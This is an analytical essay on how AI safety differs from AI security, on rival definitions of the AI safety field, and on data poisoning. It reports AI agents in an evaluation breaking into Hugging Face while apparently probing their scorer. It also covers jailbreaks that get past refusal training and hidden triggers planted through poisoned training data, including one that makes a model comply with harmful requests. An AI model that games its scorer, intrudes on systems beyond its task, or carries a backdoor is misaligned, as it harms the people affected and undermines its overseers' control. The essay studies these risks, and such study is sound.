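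Suppose a certain pattern of light on the camera makes the face-recognition door open for anyone, and this pattern occurs by chance once in a million uses. Over ten million ordinary uses, the door will wrongly open about ten times. If 100 of the ten million uses are instead by a burglar who can reproduce the pattern with a torch, the door will open for him all 100 times. The total number of wrongful openings rises to about 110, although he accounts for only one use in 100,000.

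In general, if the fault occurs by chance with probability p and a fraction q of all uses are attacks that always succeed, the overall rate of failure is

q + (1 − q)p.

Attacks cause more failures than accidents do roughly when q exceeds p. For a fault this rare, that takes only slightly more than one attack in a million uses. The formula also shows why the usual remedy, making the trigger rarer by chance, helps less than expected. Suppose the manufacturer fits a hood over the camera that makes the pattern ten times rarer by chance. Accidental openings fall from ten to one, but if the burglar's torch still works under the hood, he gets in 100 times as before. The total falls by about 8%, while a forecast based on accidents alone would have predicted a fall of 90%.

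The manufacturer could still quantify the danger if it knew q, but q is not a stable property of the door. It may be zero for years and then jump on the day someone posts a video about the torch. Qi and colleagues say that estimating security failures from historical data is "less fruitful" than estimating accidents. *The Notion of Security Risk* goes further and claims that the usual definition of risk has no place in security because it relies on probabilities. That is probably too strong. The owner of a jeweller's shop can reasonably expect more burglars than the owner of a garden shed, and can spend accordingly. But this is a judgement about people's motives, and the manufacturer can't get it by counting past openings.

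The same difference appears in how developers train models. Where ordinary training minimises the average error on the examples as they stand, *adversarial training*, a defence against inputs that an attacker has altered, tries to minimise

(1/m) Σ max L(h(x + δ), y),

where m, x, y, h and L mean the same as in the formula for ordinary training. The new element is δ, a change that the attacker makes to the input, and "max" means taking the worst such change within some limit. For each example, the procedure first looks for the alteration that does most damage to the model's answer, and then adjusts the weights so that this alteration does less. Qi and colleagues call this a minimax game, since the developer minimises what the attacker maximises.

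Qi and colleagues also point out that researchers judge accident prevention and defence against attackers by different standards. A measure that prevents nine accidents in ten counts as a success, but a defence against attackers loses most of its credit once somebody finds one attack that gets round it. Judging one kind of work by the other's standard can mislead. For example, developers collect many harmful requests and train language models to refuse them, which works quite well on similar requests, but jailbreaks get past the training easily. Some critics take this as proof that the training is worthless, but Qi and colleagues think it does reduce accidental harm and that developers should measure protection against accidents and protection against attacks separately. They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who found that a defence for image classifiers still gave substantial protection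 against ordinary distortions of the picture even though attackers had already bypassed it.

The opposite mistake is to report good average results and say little about attackers. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its language model Llama 2 and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of those five dealt with the security of AI. The count is crude evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom discuss vulnerabilities to attack systematically.

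Lin and colleagues note that aggressive adversarial training, a defense against attackers, might make a model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. A developer who treats poisoning, inference and bias as one problem called "safety" could miss that a remedy for one makes another worse.

### Misuse, accidental leaks and curious users

Real cases often don't fit either test neatly. The fraudster, for example, asks a text generator for a letter that looks as if it came from an old lady's bank, and the model writes a good one. He has exploited no vulnerability, and the model's confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is hard to classify, and in their clear example of misuse as a security problem, an attacker has to trick a model past its filters. They report that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead counts malicious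 use under safety and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, which is close to the test by direction.

If the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests, and the fraudster had used a jailbreak to get past the refusal, this would count as a security failure under both tests. So the same letter, sent to the same victim, is classified differently depending on whether the developer had tried to block such requests. A developer could turn a safety problem into a security problem by adding a weak filter, which might move the work to another department without making the victim any better off.

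Accidental leaks raise a different problem. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's model an innocent question, and the answer includes another patient's record. This is a security failure if security means keeping information confidential, but not if security requires an attacker. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines security as freedom from adversarial failures. It also holds that retrieving personal information involves no direct safety element, whether or not the means are adversarial. Although the patient has lost privacy, the leak would then count as neither a security failure, because there was no adversary, nor a safety failure, because it did the wrong kind of harm.

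The test by direction doesn't clearly classify the leak either. The leak could count as a security failure, because the system lost a property it was meant to keep, or as a safety failure, because it harmed a patient outside the system. Burns, McDermid and Dobson's version works better here. The leak does the patient no bodily harm, but it gives an employer or a blackmailer the means to hurt him later, so the system is security-critical even though nobody attacked it.

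Failures caused by curious users fall between accidents and attacks. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed strange inputs to a model for amusement, and give the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what can follow. These users intend to make the system misbehave but may not intend to hurt anyone. Avižienis and colleagues' wording supports either classification. In one place they say a malicious fault requires the objective of causing harm to the system, which a user who is only playing may not have. In another they require only the objective of altering how the system functions, which such a user does have.

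An attacker's motive makes little practical difference to a defender. A bored teenager who tries 500 unusual inputs is searching for a weakness, and if he finds one he may well tell everybody. The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how the system will hold up against him. The case for worst-case reasoning therefore depends on whether someone is searching, even if malice is the most common reason to do so.

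### When the intruder is a model

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published a report in August. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. On that account, no person had set out to attack Hugging Face, and the agents were not aiming to damage the company.

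Under the test by intent, whether the break-in is a security problem depends on who can have the intent. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all people or groups of people: hackers, criminal organisations, state agents and malicious insiders. Their general description is broader and includes anyone who tries to "achieve unauthorized objectives", which the AI agents arguably did. But Lin and colleagues also put misaligned objectives, meaning goals that differ from what the developers wanted, under safety, and the break-in fits that description too.

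Avižienis and colleagues face a similar problem, though they wrote long before such agents existed. They list "other systems" among possible intruders, with malicious software as an example, but they also class every malicious fault as human-made. These two claims are consistent for a virus, because the person who wrote it intended harm. If METR is right about the agents' motive, there was no malice in this case, so the agents could count as intruders without having introduced a malicious fault.

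Arguably, the agents had intentions of their own. They pursued a goal and took steps to reach it, which some philosophers consider enough for intention, while others would also require understanding or consciousness. Hugging Face did not need to settle that question to know which specialists to call. Its staff faced something that was looking for a way in, so they needed the methods that work against attackers.

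The event is easier to classify by the direction of harm, provided one says which system is meant. It is a security matter for Hugging Face, because the surroundings damaged its system, and a safety matter for OpenAI, because its system damaged the surroundings. OpenAI's side resembles the 2016 cleaning robot that switches off its vision to get a better score, except that the robot harmed only its own performance.

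Someone who prefers to sort by intent can keep the test by counting as an attacker anything that searches for weaknesses and exploits them, whatever its goals and even if it has none. Some of the central problems of AI safety, such as a model that exploits mistakes in its own scoring, would then look like security problems too. If only human malice counts, the break-in goes in the same class as the miscalculating pump, and an engineer who followed that classification would try to estimate the chance of another break-in from how often break-ins had happened before.

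## Competing definitions of AI safety

Researchers have given four main answers to what the field of AI safety should study: all harm from AI systems, only catastrophes, whatever the methods of safety engineering can handle, or only unintended harm. Distinguishing safety from security does not settle which answer is right. The choice has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that the field should cover all harm, conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that people who study bias and people who study catastrophe should publish in the same places.

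### Four definitions and their holders

Under the harm definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call "The Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". It doesn't matter how large the harm is, when it will happen or whether anyone intended it. The word "development" means the definition also covers harms that occur before anyone uses the system, such as those from the energy used in training or the treatment of workers who process the data. *Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a review of research directions to which philosophers can contribute, defines the field in nearly the same way. Kirk-Giannini co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the definition.

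The catastrophe definition limits the field to very large harms, chiefly from systems more capable than today's. Fearnley and Habli quote the European Network for AI Safety, a consortium of researchers and policymakers, as saying that "AI safety is about the safeguarding of humanity from uncontrollable AI scenarios". A founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute writes in the blog post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people now use "AI Safety" as shorthand for "AI x-safety", meaning protection against AI that could destroy the world or cause human extinction. The post mostly describes this usage rather than recommending it, and adds that the term also covers a larger set of concerns.

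Others with the same priorities use a narrower label. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a research agenda on "existential safety", and it admits in its preface to neglecting "many non-existential safety and social issues". Someone can write such an agenda and still accept that a biased credit score is a matter of AI safety. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini say they object to a separate discipline for existential risks under any name. Changing the label therefore could not resolve their disagreement with *ARCHES*, which would be about how to organise research.

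The catastrophe definition may not need to refer to future systems. The blog post criticises an older contrast between "short-term" and "long-term" safety for assuming that existential risk was far off, whereas the post's author thinks dangerous systems may arrive within a few years. For someone with this view, the size of the harm is what matters.

It is also unclear how many people hold the catastrophe definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them because he describes fear of losing control to more intelligent machines as the key motive for "AGI safety" research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.) Harding and Kirk-Giannini take him to mean AI safety as a whole, and point out that another researcher, Sam Bowman, uses the two terms interchangeably.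 But Ngo may have meant only one branch of the field, in which case he wasn't defining AI safety as a whole.

Lin and colleagues hold the accident definition, which applies their test by intent to the whole field, so that AI safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attacks. The harm can be of any size, from a chatbot giving a patient false medical advice because of gaps in its training data to a powerful system wiping out humanity because it has the wrong goals. They hope that separating accidents from attacks will help funders target particular risks and lawmakers write suitable rules, such as testing before release for accidents and cybersecurity standards for attacks.

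### The engineering definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the engineering definition, on which work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Engineers list hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a driverless car misreading road signs in fog. They estimate how likely each hazard is and look for ways to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view suggested in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. Engineers themselves often define what it means for an AI system to be safe, rather than which work belongs to AI safety.

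Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) applies the usual engineering definition of safety to AI: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because a risk has to be acceptable to somebody, he wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Since nobody can be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk, he recommends a *safety case*, a structured argument that sets out the evidence and assumptions so others can check them.

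Habli leaves open whether discrimination and loss of privacy are safety matters, but he wants safety engineers to consider these harms, which he calls significant "regardless of whether they fall within the scope of AI safety". One reason is that safety measures can be unfair. For example, a hospital might set its diagnostic model to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. If the model is usually uncertain about members of one ethnic group, those patients will wait longer for a diagnosis.

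He is more definite about attackers, and treats malicious harm as a security event. Intent alone is not enough, because a surgeon also intends to cut the patient.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf objects to equating safety with *value alignment*, which means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. She classes alignment as a system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do. Safety engineers also ask what harm could follow if the system does exactly that. For example, a self-driving car that takes its passengers where they want to go can still hit someone on the way. Engineers therefore add a safety requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from the car in front. Khlaaf argues that developers who treat alignment as safety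 can skip this step and assume that a system built with good intentions must be safe.

The chemical reactor in England supports Khlaaf's view, since its computer met the requirements the programmers had been given. But Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as part of safety, which goes too far. Many alignment researchers worry that a system will pursue goals that nobody wanted it to have. Such a system doesn't meet its requirements, and Khlaaf's own account of safety includes harm from such failures. Similarly, working brakes are a requirement for a car, and research on brake failure is still safety research.

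Her objection to the accident definition is that engineers look for hazards rather than for failures or accidents, because it is often unclear how a particular failure would lead to an accident. To find the hazards, she would have developers begin by describing the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. She takes the idea from self-driving cars, which may be safe on a motorway in clear weather and unsafe in a city or a storm. For AI systems in general, she suggests describing the following:

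- the application, such as finance or health;
- the people involved, including those whose data the developers used;
- the routes by which trouble can enter or spread, such as the training data;
- characteristics that the law or ethics protects, such as race and health status;
- the assets at stake, such as data and money.

Developers then work through the list, asking what harm could arise in each respect, how severe it would be and how likely it is.

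All three disputed problems would come up in such a review. The developers of the face-recognition door would have to consider whether someone could tamper with the training data, the hospital would have to consider the patients whose records it used, and the bank would have to consider race. Khlaaf treats security threats as a possible kind of hazard and mentions privacy as a concern that safety and security share. Anyone who adopts an engineering definition to exclude these problems therefore needs a narrower list of harms than hers.

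The method works less well for general-purpose models. Khlaaf notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard way of assessing a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She concludes that developers should assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use. She concedes that nobody can yet quantify the failures of large models as engineers do for control systems. She adds that many techniques for checking ordinary software don't work for these models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

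### The argument for the harm definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not rest their case on how people use the phrase "AI safety". They ask which concept it would be best to have, an approach that philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what unites the field's central research (purpose A) and help to reduce harm from AI systems (purpose B).
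2. The harm definition does both.
3. A narrower definition would cut off work that is continuous with the central research, and would make the field worse at reducing harm.
4. A wider definition would leave the field without anything to unite it.
5. The harm definition is therefore the best one.

The central research in AI safety looks miscellaneous. Some philosophers study whether almost any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, while some computer scientists build detectors for unusual inputs. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, these projects belong together because both aim to prevent harm from AI.

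Critics of the catastrophe definition argue that it would arbitrarily exclude much of this research. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such material, so a researcher who studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss part of the explanation. Some predicted catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar problems. For instance, an AI system that permanently ended democracy might begin by spreading misinformation.

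The engineering definition would exclude different projects, such as the theory of power-seeking agents and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them, because neither uses engineering methods.

For purpose B, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first prioritizes projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and governments consult its members based on what they know about preventing harm. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third communities will sometimes pass over the project that would have prevented the most harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also fear that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

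### What the harm definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition leaves out much of the research on the ethics of AI, because that research has other aims. They exclude questions about who has power over people and whether that power is legitimate. They also exclude work on transparency by people who value it for its own sake, work on accountability that seeks justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and research on how AI might make life better, for example through new forms of political representation. A project can belong to several fields at once, so the same study could be about both justice and safety.

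In the bank's case, a project to stop the model from underrating applicants of one race would count as AI safety. A project to get compensation for people the bank has already turned down would not, unless it also aimed to deter banks from doing the same again. A project to give rejected applicants an explanation would not count either if its only aim was to help them understand or challenge the decision.

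Whether these exclusions hold depends on what counts as harm, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't define. On one common view, to harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a bank refuses a loan without giving a reason, but a fair procedure would have led to the same refusal. The applicant is no worse off financially, so the lack of a reason is a problem of legitimacy rather than harm. But someone who thinks being subject to unexplained power is bad for a person in itself will call it a harm too, and research on legitimacy would then count as AI safety.

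Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that safety research takes for granted that certain outcomes are harmful and measurable, so work that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field. This is awkward for their view because someone who shows that the bank is measuring fairness in the wrong way may do more to reduce harm than someone who improves the model's score on that measure. The challenger could reply that she also aims to reduce harm, which would put her work inside the field.

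### Which research is central?

Explaining what unites AI safety research requires some prior agreement about which research is central. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples include resistance to attacks, training on people's preferences, and *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally. Someone who started instead with controlling systems smarter than their supervisors would find that defining AI safety as preventing catastrophe explains quite well what unites the field.

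There is some evidence that researchers disagree about which topics count as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares its classification of research papers with that of Roytburg and Miller, who used keywords and a language model to sort papers into ethics and safety. The two classifications share 4,317 papers. *Whose Safety?* puts 81.1% of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller class as ethics in the same category, but only 27.3% of the 1,882 they class as safety. It puts 31.0% of those 1,882 papers under reliability, 32.1% under general machine learning and 9.6% under ethics. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller follow the broad 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes robustness, while *Whose Safety?* classes robustness and much of the research on explaining models as reliability.

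Other researchers largely exclude two of the topics that Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat as central to AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument isn't circular, because they accept that the best definition may exclude some topics that people now include. But they can't choose between the four definitions without relying on disputed cases, because all four cover the undisputed ones, such as a robot that pursues the wrong goal and kills a large number of people. Purpose A therefore supports the harm definition only for people who already share Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view of which research is central.

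The claim about wider definitions has a different weakness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider definitions that are narrower or broader than theirs, but a definition can be narrower in some respects and broader in others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". This includes improvements that don't prevent harm, such as making a music player follow instructions better, but excludes fixing a credit score that is biased because the bank wants it to be. The definition is still unified, because all the work it covers helps people get the behaviour they want from a machine.

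That definition serves purpose B badly, because a text generator that perfectly obeys a fraudster is doing what its operator intends. Khlaaf's complaint about alignment also applies to the definition, but that complaint concerns harm rather than unity, so it too matters mainly for purpose B.

In the survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. According to the survey, the difference may come from the definitions of AI safety. Some people who support work on trustworthy systems might not support work on preventing extinction, or vice versa.

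### Does a shared goal make a good field?

A community that always chose the most effective way to reduce harm would, almost by definition, reduce more harm than one that didn't, but choosing projects this way doesn't require everyone who works towards the goal to belong to one field. Heart surgeons and road engineers both prevent early deaths, and a government can compare the value of a new operating theatre with that of a safer junction without treating surgery and road engineering as a single field.

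Merging fields also takes up researchers' time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, recommend that people who study toxic language from chatbots follow developments in interpretability. A researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends five of them reading about her own subject has 35 left for other work. If she spends another five reading about a neighbouring subject, she has 30 left and must get about 17% more done in each hour to make up for the loss. The extra reading may well help her that much if she wants to know why models produce both insults and bomb recipes, but this is less likely if she studies one bank's lending records.

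Fearnley and Habli, who cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper, think some distinctions between fields may be worth keeping. Even an imperfect boundary can help people work out who is responsible for a problem and which methods suit it. They add that tests of safety may become less informative if researchers mix safety with other valuable properties. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't address these benefits when they compare three communities, because they assume that how a community is organised doesn't affect how well it can judge any project.

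Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how the fields of AI safety and AI ethics engage with each other. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from two ethics conferences and the rest from an earlier collection of safety research and the websites of safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. It gave 95.4% of the papers low scores on both.

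The exact figure depends a good deal on the language model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the later numbers partly reflect the model's influence on them. Still, a moderate error rate would not remove the gap between the fields, because it is so large.

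Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work together on particular problems they share. A supporter of the harm definition could argue from the same evidence that the fields need to merge, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say this might be neither feasible nor desirable, since separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. They also see drawbacks in separation, such as researchers in one field reinventing concepts that the other already has.

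Their results suggest that some problems connect the two fields better than others. Of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, about 31% dealt with moral reasoning and none dealt with robustness and resistance to attack. Among papers that ignored the other field, the shares were about 10% and 20%. Robustness researchers may have little to gain from such contact, or nobody may have looked for the gains yet. But model bias, which raises the question of whose values a model should follow, seems likely to benefit more from closer contact than data poisoning would.

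Much of purpose B is therefore compatible with separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that somebody should compare projects across the whole range of harms, but a funder or a government could do that while researchers stay in their specialities. Their argument is stronger on who advises governments. If officials who want advice on "AI safety" invite only specialists in catastrophe, they may never hear from anyone who understands the bank.

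### Aims, claims and results

The harm definition classifies projects by their aims, so it is easy to claim that a project qualifies. A company might train a more capable model and say that its purpose is to reduce harm, because a less careful competitor would otherwise build one first. This is AI safety research if a sincere statement of purpose is enough. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether the project could reduce harm, and people disagree about that.

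Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint about the catastrophe definition. They imagine two papers that report similar experiments on present-day models, but only one presents its results as a lesson about future systems. Under the catastrophe definition, only that paper counts as safety research, although the experiments contribute the same. But two papers with similar experiments can also differ in whether their authors aim to reduce harm. If a statistician builds a detector for unusual data out of curiosity and a colleague builds the same detector to protect patients, only the colleague is working in the field.

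They could answer by taking "aimed at" to describe the project rather than its author's intentions. A fire door is aimed at stopping fires even if the carpenter cares only about his wages. On this reading, the statistician's detector counts if an informed person would expect its use to prevent harm from AI systems, and the company can't make its new model count just by saying that it does. Researchers must then settle factual disputes before they know what belongs to the field. That may be acceptable, since funders have to settle the same disputes anyway, but it makes the definition less simple than it looks.

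### Would work on catastrophe suffer?

People who fear extinction from AI have a reason to want a separate field, because in a merged one they would compete for money and attention with research on bias, privacy and misinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risks would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that a community that judges work on its merits would still put it first if it reduced harm more than other work. They suspect it will turn out not to, in which case they think the money should go elsewhere.

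This principle is hard to fault, but it depends on people being able to judge merit. Suppose one project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and another would prevent 500 deaths from bad medical advice. With eight billion people alive, the first would save 8,000 lives on average, so it looks 16 times as good. But if it really lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average and is far worse. A funding committee could not find out by experiment which number is right. The ranking also changes if the committee counts people who have not yet been born, and its members may disagree on ethical grounds about whether to count them.

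A committee in this position will probably prefer projects whose results it can check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems, and they count this in favour of their definition. This preference also gives researchers who study catastrophic risks a reason for concern, because a procedure meant to reward merit may instead reward whatever is easy to measure. However, a separate field whose results nobody can check can protect bad work, and may spend years on projects that help no one.

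A sensible committee could reserve part of its budget for risks it can't estimate well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this, because spreading money across uncertain options can be a good way to reduce harm. Much of the remaining disagreement is then about whether real committees would do this without people in a separate field arguing for it.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues for a broader mandate on different grounds. To the objection that fixes for today's systems will not work on a superintelligent one, it replies that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed into today's strict rules over decades as people learned from failures. This is a good argument for studying present systems, but people could learn from aircraft crashes because each one killed relatively few people. If the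 feared event is extinction, engineers will have to learn from smaller failures beforehand, and it is uncertain how closely those will resemble a failure that could cause extinction.

So the argument for the harm definition works best as advice to funders and governments to consider every kind of harm. It is a weaker argument for abolishing specialities, and appealing to the field's central research does little to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

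### What each definition implies

The table shows which of the three disputed problems count as AI safety under each of the four definitions. The entries follow from the definitions' wording and from remarks by people who hold them, but could change depending on the technical details of each problem.

| Definition | Data poisoning | Training-set inference | Model bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Safety, if the work aims to prevent harm. It does not matter that an attacker is involved. | Safety, because loss of privacy is on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list of harms. | Safety, except for work that aims only at compensation or explanation. |
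| Catastrophe | Safety only if the poisoned model could do damage on a vast scale. | Almost never safety. | Rarely safety, unless the work also helps people to control far more capable systems. |
| Engineering | A hazard for Khlaaf. A security event for Habli if someone causes harm maliciously. | Safety if privacy is among the harms. Khlaaf includes it, and Habli leaves the question open. | Safety if it injures people, as when a model misses an illness. Otherwise it depends on the list of harms. |
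| Accident | Security, because someone intends it. | Security when someone attacks the model. An accidental leak could be safety. | Safety if nobody intended the bias. Deliberate bias has no clear place. |

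## Data poisoning

Anyone who can change a model's training examples can change how it behaves. An attacker may want the model to perform badly overall, or to work normally until a hidden trigger appears. These aims differ in how much false data they require and in how likely the developer is to notice.

### How false readings move an average

An average is about the simplest model anyone can train. Suppose a waterworks has 1,000 readings of a pollutant, spread evenly between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. It treats the average as the normal level and sounds an alarm at twice that level, which is 20. Then someone slips in ten false readings of 1,000. The average becomes

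(1,000 × 10 + 10 × 1,000) / 1,010 ≈ 19.8,

and the alarm now sounds only at 39.6. Water with a level of 30 would reach people's taps without a warning, although 99% of the readings are true.

Ten readings can do this because the average minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the readings, so a distant reading pulls on it much harder than a near one. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, minimizes the sum of the distances themselves, so every reading pulls equally hard, however far away it is. The ten false readings move the median only five places along the list, from 10 to about 10.01, and an alarm based on it would hardly change.

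The median resists poisoning by ignoring extreme readings, so it would also ignore genuine ones, such as a storm that occasionally raises the level to 1,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a simplified model that caps extreme values. A higher cap keeps more of the genuine extremes but gives the poisoned data more influence.

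They also ask how the damage grows with the share of bad data. With 20 false readings instead of ten, the waterworks' average moves by 19.4 instead of 9.8, and its mean squared error on the honest readings rises by nearly four times as much. Halder and colleagues prove that this is the usual pattern when the training problem is mathematically smooth and the amount of poison is small: the damage grows with the square of the share. But when they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage followed

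Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the share of poisoned text and C is a constant. Δ is the relative increase in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A developer therefore can't safely use the simple theory to predict how much a given amount of bad data will hurt a large model.

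### The same readings from a broken sensor

Suppose that nobody forged the ten readings and they came from a sensor with a loose wire. The data are the same, the average still rises to 19.8, switching to the median fixes it equally well, and the people who drink the water are in the same danger. Yet under the accident definition, which limits AI safety to unintended harm, the broken sensor is a safety problem and the forgery is a security problem. Lin and colleagues explicitly include unintended harm from uncertain training data under safety.

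The security label does add information about what will happen next. After replacing a broken sensor, an engineer can expect the trouble to stop, and she can estimate from the record of similar sensors when another will break. But if she deletes forged readings, the forger can still send more. If he works for a factory that wants to dump waste in the river, he will probably send them just before it does so, and she can't predict the date from how often false readings occurred in the past.

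A forger can also adapt. Suppose the waterworks starts to reject every reading above 100. This completely solves the problem of the broken sensor, which keeps reporting 1,000, but the forger can switch to readings of 99. Ten of these raise the average only to about 10.9, so he needs 124 to bring it back to 19.8. Even then, the median would be only about 10.1, and to control it he would need more false readings than honest ones. A defence that makes an attack harder is therefore useful even if it doesn't make the attack impossible.

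The label also suggests checking *provenance*, the record of where data came from. A provenance check would pass the broken sensor's readings, because they came from the sensor, but it might stop a forger. If it identified him later, the waterworks could delete everything he had sent, including readings of 10.5 that nobody would have suspected. Testing the sensor against a sample of known strength would find the loose wire, but not a forger who had never touched the sensor.

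At first, though, the waterworks staff have only ten strange numbers and don't know whether a mechanical fault or a forger produced them. They can't tell whether the problem is one of safety or security until they have investigated, so the distinction is a poor way to decide who should investigate. A safety team that stopped at the first plausible mechanical explanation could leave a forger in place.

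### Hidden triggers

The forged readings make the waterworks' estimate worse for everyone. Qi and colleagues classify this kind of poisoning as an attack on availability, because the model may become too inaccurate to use. They classify a hidden trigger as an attack on integrity, because the model remains usable but also does things its developers did not intend.

A small change to the example shows why the two behave differently. Suppose the waterworks' model learns a separate normal level for each maintenance code that staff attach to readings, and the forger gives his ten readings a code that no genuine reading has. The normal level for every ordinary code stays at 10, so tests on ordinary readings reveal nothing wrong. For the unused code, the model learns that 1,000 is normal, so anyone who later enters that code can stop a reading of 1,000 from setting off the alarm.

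Adding a million accurate readings would not help, because none of them has the code. Taking the median would not help either, because the median of ten readings of 1,000 is 1,000. Whether the trigger works depends on how many examples contain it, not on their share of the dataset.

All of a language model's training examples adjust the same weights, so clean text might dilute or overwrite what the model has learned about a trigger. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

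### The 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) tested data poisoning on large language models (LLMs) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) collaborated on the study. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Because developers train larger models on more text, larger models would be harder to poison under that assumption.

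Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on about 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

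The hidden behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of its output with and without the phrase, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every model size, with rises of more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

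It is not certain why the number stays nearly constant. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the larger amount of clean text.

Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples when they continued training an existing model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. In another experiment, they poisoned *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Complying with harmful requests is more worrying than producing gibberish, but the attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder to reach than the public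 web.

After *pretraining*, the long first stage on general text, developers train the model further to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish trigger would survive this further training. In the German experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks the result is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all.

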